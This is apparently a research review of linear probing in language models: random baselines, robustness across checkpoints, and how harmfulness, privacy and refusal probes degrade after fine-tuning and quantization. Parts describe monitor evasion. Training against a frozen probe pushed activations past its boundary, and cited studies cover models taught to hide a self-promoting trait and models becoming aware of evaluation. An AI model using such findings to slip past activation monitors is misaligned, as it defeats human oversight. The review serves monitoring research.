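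*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained model into a statistical test. The name comes from an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The test fits the same kind of probe to B copies of the model with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

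With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to three concepts:

- **Sentiment of film reviews:** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random copies.
- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of place names:** In Pythia-160M, a probe for latitude and longitude explained about 45% of the variance using the trained embeddings alone. After random layers had processed those embeddings, it still explained about 38%. The trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

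Failing this test means that the probe's score is poor evidence that training added anything. The trained model may still contain the information, because the tokens themselves may supply most of it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction by calling information decodable if a linear probe can extract it, but emergent only if the trained model also beats a random model of the same architecture.

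The score also depends on the size of the probe's training set. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. At tagging parts of speech, a probe on the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind one on the best trained network when both used all the labelled data, but with 1% of the data it did worse than giving each word its most common tag.

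Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of data could memorise which words occur together and how to tag them. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify neighbouring words from a single activation. The classifiers were more accurate on activations from the untrained network than on those from any trained one. These classifiers had a hidden layer, so they could memorise more than a linear probe can, but the same check works for linear probes. If a score at an early checkpoint drops sharply when the probe has few training examples, memorised vocabulary is a likely explanation.

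Another control, from *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), gives each word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe that relies only on word identity should learn the random tags just as well as the real ones.

Vocabulary rarely explains the whole score of a trained model. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that random models did better than always guessing the most common answer, but fell far short of trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in three newer models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 after training. A study of a series of checkpoints should therefore report how far each fresh probe beats both chance and the probe at step 0.

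### What keeps changing after accuracy levels off?

Once a probe is almost always right, its accuracy can't show much further change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* therefore measures how much noise it takes to make a probe fail. Reblitz-Richardson fits the probe to clean activations, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations. The critical noise is the smallest σ on a grid from 0.1 to 100 at which accuracy falls below 0.6, and a lower value means a more fragile representation.

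Noise of this kind moves an activation along the probe's direction by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ. If every example lies on the correct side of the boundary at distance r, accuracy under noise is Φ(r/σ). This falls below 0.6 once σ exceeds about 4r, so critical noise reflects how far the examples are from the boundary. Doubling every activation doubles both r and the critical noise without making the concept any easier to read.

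The main experiment used 240 pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as a sentence about betraying someone and one about greeting them. The table shows results for some of the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B.

| Step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.12 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
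| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.31 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.44 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.56 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.69 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy hardly changed, but critical noise fell by about three-quarters. Most of that fall was an effect of scale, because the activations had apparently shrunk and the same amount of noise had a larger effect. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to the same typical size at every layer and checkpoint, then refitted the probes, the average critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

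The paper's results suggest that comparisons between checkpoints need a correction for scale, as comparisons between layers do. Early, middle and late layers all became more fragile in raw units after step 10,000, and the correction removed the average decline in robustness. The paper nevertheless treats scale as a problem only for comparisons between layers, and recommends uncorrected noise for following one layer across checkpoints.

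Moral content that depends on context became readable later in training. A second dataset keeps the verb the same and changes a milder word, so that someone lies either to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The sentences follow four patterns. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words with the other three. Accuracy was 0.55 at step 0, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 from step 9,000.

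In the fully trained model, this accuracy was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a bag-of-words classifier, which is good evidence that the late probes detect more than vocabulary. But the simpler probe for morally loaded words had already passed 0.7 at step 1,000, when the harder test would have shown little. So whether a model has had a moral concept "all along" depends on which test we use to define the concept.

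After about step 9,000, the corrected noise and the transfer between sentence patterns change little. The directions could still be moving, because both measures use fresh probes and would stay flat even if the whole representation rotated.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that models with equal probe accuracy can still differ. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. After correcting for scale, the critical noise was 1.75 for the stories, 1.87 for Darwin and 1.37 for the repeated statements. The 95% interval for the difference between stories and statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect may be very small.

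### A truth signal that grows during training

Readability doesn't always level off so early. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) measured how well probes could tell true contexts from false ones in Pythia-6.9B. Each input contained four factual statements, and the first three, which formed the context, were either all true or all false.

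The table also shows how often the model completed the final statement correctly and the entropy gap, which is how much the model's uncertainty about the last token differs between false and true contexts.

| Step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.435 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
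| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 40,000 | 0.727 | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 110,000 | 0.849 | 0.485 | 0.835 |
| 120,000 | 0.842 | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The truth probe did no better than guessing for the first 1,000 steps, then improved over most of training. The table has no error bars, and the dip at step 130,000 suggests that differences of about 0.05 may be noise. Even so, the truth probe was clearly slower than the moral probe, which was close to its ceiling by step 4,000. The truth probe took tens of thousands of steps to reach 0.8, although both models see about 2 million tokens per step.

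Ravfogel and colleagues explain the signal by noting that false statements cluster in text. In a collection of news articles with annotated events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

They tested this idea on sequences of the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a model has memorised the facts and there are many possible attributes. Knowing which kind of sequence it has then lowers its loss on y′ by

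H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The benefit is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In a one-layer transformer, the signal comes from comparing y with the attribute the model has stored for x. Attention adds the contributions of x and y. If y is correct, parts of the two contributions cancel and leave a shorter vector. The normalisation step divides the vector by its length, so a component that is the same in every sequence ends up larger after a correct y than after an incorrect one. A linear probe can read this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the two cases at that position in this model.

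A small transformer trained with ρ = 0.99 memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. In Pythia, the probe was already improving while the model was still learning the facts. The truth signal in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues did not find that normalisation creates it. The small model shows one way a truth signal can arise, but other mechanisms probably also contribute in Pythia.

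If this account is right, the probe detects whether a statement matches associations common in the training text. Statements that match are usually true, but the probe could also classify a widespread misconception as true.

### Two kinds of representation behind an accurate probe

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that an accurate probe is compatible with two very different representations. In what the paper calls a linear world model, the probed factors, such as the positions of objects in an image, account for most of the variation in the activations. In a kernel machine, the network turns its input into many nonlinear features, most of which vary for reasons other than the probed factors. A weighted sum of enough random features can recover almost any smooth function of the input, so the probe can succeed even if the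 network never learned the factor.

They propose three diagnostics. **Reverse predictivity** measures how well the factors predict the activations, as the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the factors explains. For example, suppose the activations have 100 independent coordinates with equal variance, and one of them carries the factor. A probe can read the factor perfectly, but reverse predictivity is 0.01. If that coordinate had 99% of the total variance, reverse predictivity would be 0.99.

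**Spectral concentration** tests whether the factors explain the directions in which the activations vary most. It rescales those directions to equal variance and measures how much of them the factors predict. **Transfer across conditions** tests whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another, such as the same scenes drawn in a different style.

In a simulation with two factors and 1,024 features, probes read the factors almost perfectly from both a trained network and a random one. But reverse predictivity was 0.99 in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 in one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 in the random network. The two leading directions accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the penalised network and 25% in the random one. Transfer was less useful in very wide networks, where random features worked almost as well.

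The researchers then tested real vision models, including DINOv3-B/16. The table shows its results on drawings of people and animals in two styles. The factors are the positions of the people and animals.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions that the probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the 32 leading directions that positions explain | 0.17 | 0.02 |
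| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The pretrained model falls between the two extremes. A better choice of penalty raised the random model's ordinary probe score from 0.33 to 0.66, so this score separates the models less well than it appears to in the table. Results on other image sets were mixed. On two of them, pretraining made the factors easier to read but lowered reverse predictivity.

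Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, and their first two diagnostics would have to be applied to them with care. A single concept can explain no more of the variance than the highest-variance direction does, so even a cleanly represented concept may score low. The few very large coordinates in the residual stream would also dominate any measure based on variance. Testing transfer across conditions avoids these problems and is easier to apply to one concept.

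### How can two equally accurate probes disagree?

Their argument concerns one network at a time. Several cues may predict the label, and probes refitted at each checkpoint may rely on different ones. The penalty on large weights favours cues with a large spread in the activations. If training strengthens one cue and weakens another, successive probes can switch from the weakened cue to the strengthened one with no change in score.

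In the invented example below, a fresh probe for harmfulness at an early checkpoint flags prompts with alarming words, and another at a late checkpoint flags requests for step-by-step instructions.

| Kind of prompt | Early probe | Late probe | Number in test set | Number in new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, both cues | Flag | Flag | 450 | 100 |
| Harmful, alarming words only | Flag | Pass | 25 | 200 |
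| Harmful, instructions only | Pass | Flag | 25 | 200 |
| Harmless, neither cue | Pass | Pass | 450 | 100 |
| Harmless, alarming words only | Flag | Pass | 25 | 200 |
| Harmless, instructions only | Pass | Flag | 25 | 200 |

On the test set, each probe is right on 950 of 1,000 prompts and has an AUC of 0.95, yet the two disagree on 100 prompts. On the new set, where one cue often appears without the other, the same probes are each right on 600 prompts and disagree on 800. A researcher who saw only the test scores would report that harmfulness was equally readable throughout training, though neither probe detects harmfulness itself.

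### Do two probes read the same concept?

**Agreement on individual examples** is the easiest test to run, because the experimenter already has both probes' scores for the same prompts. But two highly accurate probes must agree on most examples. If each is 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90% of examples, and on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²) if their errors are independent.

Shared errors are more informative. On 1,000 examples, two such probes would share about 2 or 3 mistakes if their errors were independent, and all 50 if the probes were identical. Some shared mistakes may come from wrong labels, so an experimenter should inspect them. The correlation between the two probes' scores within each class is also useful, since the label can't inflate it. Comparing two probes fitted to different prompts at the same checkpoint shows how much agreement to expect when the model hasn't changed.

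**Transfer to new data** tests whether the probes still agree when the cues no longer occur together. The new set should contain, for example, alarming but harmless prompts and harmful prompts in mild language. Probes can have equal accuracy on such a set and still disagree, as the two scores of 60% in the example show. The experimenter should therefore compare the probes' decisions prompt by prompt and check whether both succeed and fail on the same kinds of prompt.

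**Intervening** goes further, because it can separate cues that always occur together in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal variables A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either variable is 1. On ordinary inputs, an explanation using only A fits as well as one using only B. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, but the explanation using only B predicts 0.

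For probes, the simplest intervention is to edit the prompt. In the example, adding an alarming word to a harmless request should raise the early probe's score but not the late probe's. An experimenter can also add each probe's direction to the activations at its own checkpoint and compare the effects on the output. Ravfogel and colleagues added the mean-difference direction for truth to a middle layer of one model, Llama 3 8B. The model then tended to give correct answers a higher probability, even after false statements.

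If intervening on the two directions has clearly different effects, the probes may be detecting different things, or later layers may have changed how they use the same information. If neither intervention has an effect, that is weak evidence of whether the probes match. The model may represent the concept without using it for that output, or another pathway may compensate for the intervention.

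## After pretraining, which old probes fail and which keep working?

Training a fresh probe shows whether a concept is still readable, but not whether an existing probe will work on the next version of the model. After pretraining, old probes nearly always keep working when the model is quantized. Fine-tuning often makes them work less well, and how much depends on the concept, the prompts and probably the token position. Probes for harmful requests can keep almost all of their AUC even when the model has changed a lot, while probes for personal information often fail.

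### Reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha provide the cleanest comparison because they tested both a frozen and a refitted probe on the same checkpoints. They used a version of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for coding tasks. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, then added distracting text and a question about one of the names. A probe at the last token had to pick the right task from 25 candidates. Guessing among the tasks in the prompt would be right at most 17% of the time.

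As the first section showed, the frozen probe lost 0.150 of its accuracy. Refitting it would have prevented about half of that loss (0.078). The other 0.072 came from a fall in decodability.

A fitted probe's score doesn't measure how much information the activations contain, so these numbers don't establish that the first half is rotation or that the second half is lost information. For example, in another experiment, on Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one decoder to the model's final activation and another to the scores that the model computes from that activation for each possible answer. The scores can't contain any information about the right answer that the activation lacks. Yet at step 1,000, on questions that the model got wrong, the decoder that used the scores gave the right answer a much higher probability on average than the other decoder did.

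The activation has far more coordinates than there are candidate answers, and each class had only 20 training examples, so the decoder that used the activation probably overfitted. Similarly, the refitted probe's lower accuracy after reinforcement learning could mean that the pairing had become harder to learn from a limited sample, or that the model now stored it nonlinearly.

The transfer gap of 0.078 may not come from a rotation either. The probe has a weight vector w_k for each of the 25 candidate tasks and picks the task with the highest score. If training adds the same vector b to every activation, task k's score changes by w_k·b, which differs between tasks. Suppose the right task scores 2.0 and a wrong one 1.5, and the shift adds 0 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The probe now picks the wrong task even though nothing has rotated, and new offsets would fix the error. Such shifts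 can change accuracy without changing the AUC for a two-way concept.

The fall in decodability may not be robust. In a separate test on the same series of checkpoints, with ten pairs per prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, but the refitted probe showed no detectable trend. Post-training can also make this kind of information easier to read. In OLMo-2 7B, a fresh probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

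### Which updates damage old probes?

Duan tested many more old probes, though usually without a fresh one for comparison. The benchmark uses two assistants, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and probes for four concepts:

- **Privacy:** whether a text contains personal information.
- **Harmfulness:** whether a prompt from the WildGuardMix dataset is harmful.
- **High stakes:** whether a synthetic prompt describes a high-stakes or low-stakes situation on the same topic.
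- **Refusal:** whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one.

For each concept, Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, using a different 85% of the training examples each time. Duan then tested the frozen probes on 9 updated versions of Gemma and 12 of Qwen. Each test of one probe on one updated model is a "cell", and there are 2,520 in total.

Some of the updates only quantized the model. Others used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Duan trained three such additions, for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information, and ran each one both as a separate part of the model and merged into its weights. The final update used QLoRA to train an addition for safety on top of a 4-bit model. Duan counts an AUC loss of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as an operational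 failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
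| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for 752 of the 768 big drops. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, big drops stayed below 7% under quantization and above 35% under each kind of fine-tuning. Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the LoRA weights were merged, so the damage came from the change in weights and not from how the model ran.

The 720 LoRA cells are not independent because they come from only 24 combinations of model, concept and fine-tuning task, so the confidence intervals around the percentages are too narrow. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three tasks. The table alone therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning a quantized model is worse than fine-tuning an ordinary one.

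The concept mattered about as much as the update. This table averages over all the updates, including quantization.

| Concept | Median AUC before update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

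The contrast is wider under fine-tuning alone. Quantization caused only 16 big drops in total, so at least 344 of the 420 privacy cells under fine-tuning (82%) had a big drop. For refusal, at most 50 of 420 did (12%).

Some of this spread comes from the AUC scale, which compresses differences near 1. Under the round-cloud formula, a 0.05 fall in AUC means losing about 35% of the separation between the classes for a probe that starts at 0.993, but only about 19% for one that starts at 0.848. Privacy probes still do worst when we convert the median changes to separation, with a loss of about 31%, compared with about 8% for refusal probes. The order also depends on how the probe is used. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median fall in the share of positives caught was 12 percentage points for high stakes and 7 for privacy.

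Most of Duan's results are changes from the base score, S(s,t) − S(s,s), which combine the transfer gap with any change in decodability. Duan also fitted new probes in 42 cells, where the two can be separated. The median recovery in those cells was 98%, so almost all of a typical loss was a transfer gap, compared with about half in the reinforcement learning study. The new probes could still have done badly too for a few concepts or layers without much effect on the median.

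### Harm probes after distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos tested frozen probes after much heavier training and found almost no loss. Each of the four base models has two successors: a distilled model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples selected with its reasoning model R1, and the developer's own instruction-tuned assistant. The table gives the rotation of the mean-difference direction and the AUCs on XSTest.

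| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Probe on base | Same probe on successor | Fresh probe on successor | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.023 |
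| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.010 |

The frozen probe's AUC rose in five of the eight successors. Fresh probes did better in all eight, because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly more clearly than the base models do. The frozen probes kept their performance but didn't fully benefit from this improvement. Rotation size didn't predict the gap between fresh and frozen probes. A rotation of 17.4° came with a gap of 0.025, and one of 34.9° with a gap of 0.006.

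These results don't rule out modest losses. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 95% interval for the change extends down to −0.045, and that interval is too narrow because the rounds share some training data.

### Why did the probes do better than the angle predicts?

If the two classes form round clouds, a frozen probe at an angle θ to the new mean difference keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. Tsatsos measured the fraction actually kept by converting each AUC to a separation and dividing the frozen probe's separation by the fresh probe's.

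| Distilled model | cos θ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The prediction fails if the mean difference turns towards a noisy direction. Suppose the classes in the base model are 3 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and the old probe reads that direction. Training does not change this difference but adds a difference of 2 along a second, perpendicular direction. The mean difference has then turned by 34°, and cos θ is 0.83.

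The old probe still gets a separation of 3, because it doesn't use the second direction. How much separation it misses depends on the noise along that direction. If the standard deviation there is also 1, a fresh probe gets √(3² + 2²) = 3.61, and the old one gets 83% of that, as the angle predicts. If the standard deviation is 2, the second direction adds only 1 unit of separation before the two are combined, so a fresh probe gets √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 and the old one gets 95% of that.

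Tsatsos offers a similar explanation, that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read, but treats the whole pattern as exploratory. That caution is justified because the errors on the shares are between 0.11 and 0.19, and in the instruction-tuned models two shares were above cos θ and two below. The prediction also implies only a small loss in AUC. For the distilled Llama model, cos θ predicts an AUC of about 0.886 for the frozen probe, which scored 0.897.

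### Did the surviving probes detect harm?

A probe can keep working after an update because it detects something simpler than the concept it is named for. Tsatsos tested this on a second set of prompts that the probes never saw in training: toxic prompts and alarming but harmless ones from OR-Bench, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

The base models' probes were very good at recognising alarming topics but much less good at recognising harm within those topics. They separated OR-Bench's toxic prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions with AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998, but from OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts with AUCs of only 0.669 to 0.840. With the alarming but harmless prompts, they beat the text-only classifier, which uses short sequences of characters, by 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but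 harmless prompts.

Frozen probes transferred well on this set by the usual comparison with their original scores, but less well by comparison with fresh probes. Their AUCs changed by −0.015 to +0.042 in the distilled models and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 in the instruction-tuned ones. The largest improvement was in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, where the frozen probe rose from 0.702 to about 0.755, but a fresh probe scored 0.815. That transfer gap of 0.06 was the largest in the study, and the gap in the instruction-tuned Llama model was almost as large.

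### How far do directions turn at different stages?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to turn directions more than later stages do. Maruyama and Pace found that their harm directions turned most during SFT. The OLMo 3 directions in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* followed the same pattern, turning by 34° to 44° between the base model and SFT and hardly moving afterward. Each OLMo 3 direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing the speaker as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator.

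Decodability also changed mainly at SFT, when the AUC for separating benchmark questions from real conversations rose. It then stayed roughly level. The study measured how far the direction turned, but it didn't apply the base model's direction to the later versions, so it doesn't show how much worse an old probe would have performed.

Steering the models by adding the direction to their activations made them mention being tested more often. This effect grew stronger at each later stage, in a narrower range of layers, even though the direction itself barely changed. This suggests that later layers had changed how they respond to it.

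Results conflict on how much reinforcement learning changes a concept's direction. The last stage of OLMo 3's post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, barely moved the evaluation direction. In the four models that Tsatsos dropped because reinforcement learning had hardly changed them, the harm direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the base model's. But Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a large turn in Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi used 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and compared the model with a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems.

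The mean-difference directions before and after had an average cosine of 0.453 (63°) over the 28 layers. The cosine was lowest around layer 15, at 0.17 (80°). The weights of the fitted probes gave almost the same average, 0.445. Fresh probes still had an AUC of 1.00 on both versions.

Nabi didn't test the old direction on the new model. It might still have worked, because the classes were so far apart. If they formed round clouds 6 standard deviations apart, a vector 63° from the best direction would have an AUC of 0.97, and one at 80° would have 0.77. The newly trained probes' perfect scores are also weak evidence about reasoning, because a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.991.

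The change was surprisingly large. At the last layer, activations for the same prompt before and after training had an average cosine of 0.49, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 in Tsatsos's distilled models, which were trained much more heavily than most. Nabi doesn't know the public model's exact training settings, so something besides reinforcement learning may have contributed.

### Does the token position matter?

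*Represented but misread* used probes to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text, in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One set of probes read the average activation over the text, and another set of the same kind read the activation at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. At every layer, the study applied the base model's probe to the post-trained model and vice versa, then compared both with freshly trained probes.

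The average shortfall at the text positions was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth, compared with 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper layers at the last position. For scale, a drop in separation from 2 d′ to 1 d′ lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.

At the text positions, 89% of scores on textbook summaries and 67% on newspaper articles were at the test's maximum, too high to reveal a loss. Short chat messages are therefore the most informative texts. Fresh probes had a separation of 1.3 to 2.5 d′ on them, and the largest shortfall was 0.16, so the difference between the two positions seems real.

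The probes were not completely frozen, because each checkpoint's activations were standardised with that checkpoint's own means and standard deviations. As in the earlier stretching example, this can recover some of the lost performance. A fully frozen probe could do worse at either position.

This is probably because the model has to represent the words of a text in much the same way before and after post-training, while the last position has to produce an answer, and post-training changes how the model answers. Swapping some activations between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, in both directions, supports this explanation. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, swapping the text's activations had no effect on the models' judgments of textbook summaries. Swapping the activations at positions after the text transferred much or all of the change that fine-tuning had made.

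The stability at text positions may come mostly from vocabulary. On the short chats, a probe that used only the average of the input embeddings had a separation of 1.48 d′, about the same as probes deep in the network. There is little reason for post-training to change how a model represents which words are in a text.

Decodability also fell at the last position. In four of the six model families, probes fitted there after post-training scored 0.4 to 0.9 d′ lower on at least one set of texts than probes fitted before it. Refitting the old probes would therefore not have restored their original performance in those cases.

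### What explains the disagreement?

By Duan's standard, fine-tuning caused a big drop in nearly half of Duan's cells but in none of Tsatsos's probes, even though Tsatsos's training was probably heavier. Part of this difference comes from the test data. Duan's refusal probe and Tsatsos's harm probe have different names, but both separate the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. The two studies roughly agree on this dataset, where Duan's refusal probes had few big drops and a median change of only −0.005.

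In Duan's benchmark, the harmfulness probe had more than four times as many big drops as the refusal probe, under the same updates and at the same layers. Both probes are about harm, so the prompts may matter as much as the concept. But each concept has its own dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the concept. Changing the texts can hurt a probe's performance more than changing the model does. In *Represented but misread*, probes fitted on newspaper articles ranked chat messages backwards within a single model, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

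Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because personal information is a fine detail of the text, represented in low-variance directions that are easy to displace, though the benchmark didn't test this. Another suggestion is that some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handle personal information. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller experiment privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each of three updates, including updates for safety. By contrast, the harmfulness probe degraded mainly under safety training and hardly at all under privacy training.

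The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Tsatsos chose layers using the base model, which could have hidden failures elsewhere, but also tested mean-difference directions at every layer and found that the largest loss in AUC was 0.030. In Duan's benchmark, LoRA damaged probes at most depths, so the failures were not confined to unusual layers.

Token position is a more plausible cause. Duan's probes read the end of a chat-formatted prompt, close to where the model starts its answer, while Tsatsos's read the user's last words. Neither study tested the other's positions. Duan did compare positions in 12 cells, where AUC fell by 0.030 for probes on the prompt and 0.082 for probes on the model's response. This fits the idea that probes closer to the output are less stable. But Duan's refusal probes also read the last prompt token and still worked well, so position can't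 be the only factor.

The size of the update alone does not explain the damage well, since the heavier training did less damage. No study varied the amount of training while keeping the concept, prompts and position the same. Duan repeated the safety fine-tuning with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC differed by at most 0.024 across seeds, so an unlucky training run is not the cause.

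Duan argues that quantization is meant to preserve the model's function, while fine-tuning can freely move its representations. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark measured only how outcomes differed between the two kinds of update.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, come closer to a controlled test. They trained models on synthetic documents describing an AI with an unusual trait, such as a tendency to promote itself. They either trained the assistant on the documents directly, or trained the base model on them and then added the resulting weight change to the assistant.

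Frozen probes from the original assistant classified statements as being about real or fictional things. In Qwen3-14B, their AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training, but only to 0.75 with the other method. After a second stage of training, which taught the models to hide the trait, the AUCs rose to 0.75 and 0.83, respectively. In Llama-3.3-70B, all the AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

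The same documents can therefore affect an old probe differently depending on which checkpoint is trained on them. But the training also changed the models' beliefs. After direct training, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be correct readings of the new beliefs. Fresh probes would help to distinguish these cases from real probe failures, but Nutter and colleagues don't report any for this comparison.

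Duan also tried to predict, before an update, how much it would change a probe's AUC. With only the model, concept, update and layer as inputs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.669. Adding measurements of the base model's probes and activations raised it only to 0.703. For models outside its training data, the predictor ranked results little better than simple averages over past results did. The known factors help rank risks within a benchmark, but they aren't yet enough to predict whether a particular probe will keep working in a new model.

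None of these updates trained the model against the probe. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, training against a frozen probe shifted the models' activations across its decision boundary, so the probe no longer detected harmfulness, even though harmfulness was still linearly readable.

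## Can a failed probe be repaired without new labels?

A method called realignment can often restore an old probe's ranking without new labels. If training has moved the activations by roughly one affine map, unlabelled prompts are enough to estimate that map and undo it. The old threshold may still give wrong decisions afterwards, and realignment can't recover information that the new checkpoint has lost.

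The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new checkpoints.
2. Record two activations for each prompt, h from the old checkpoint and h′ from the new one, at the probe's layer and token position.
3. Fit a map that predicts h from h′.
4. For each new input, apply the map to its activation and pass the result to the old probe.

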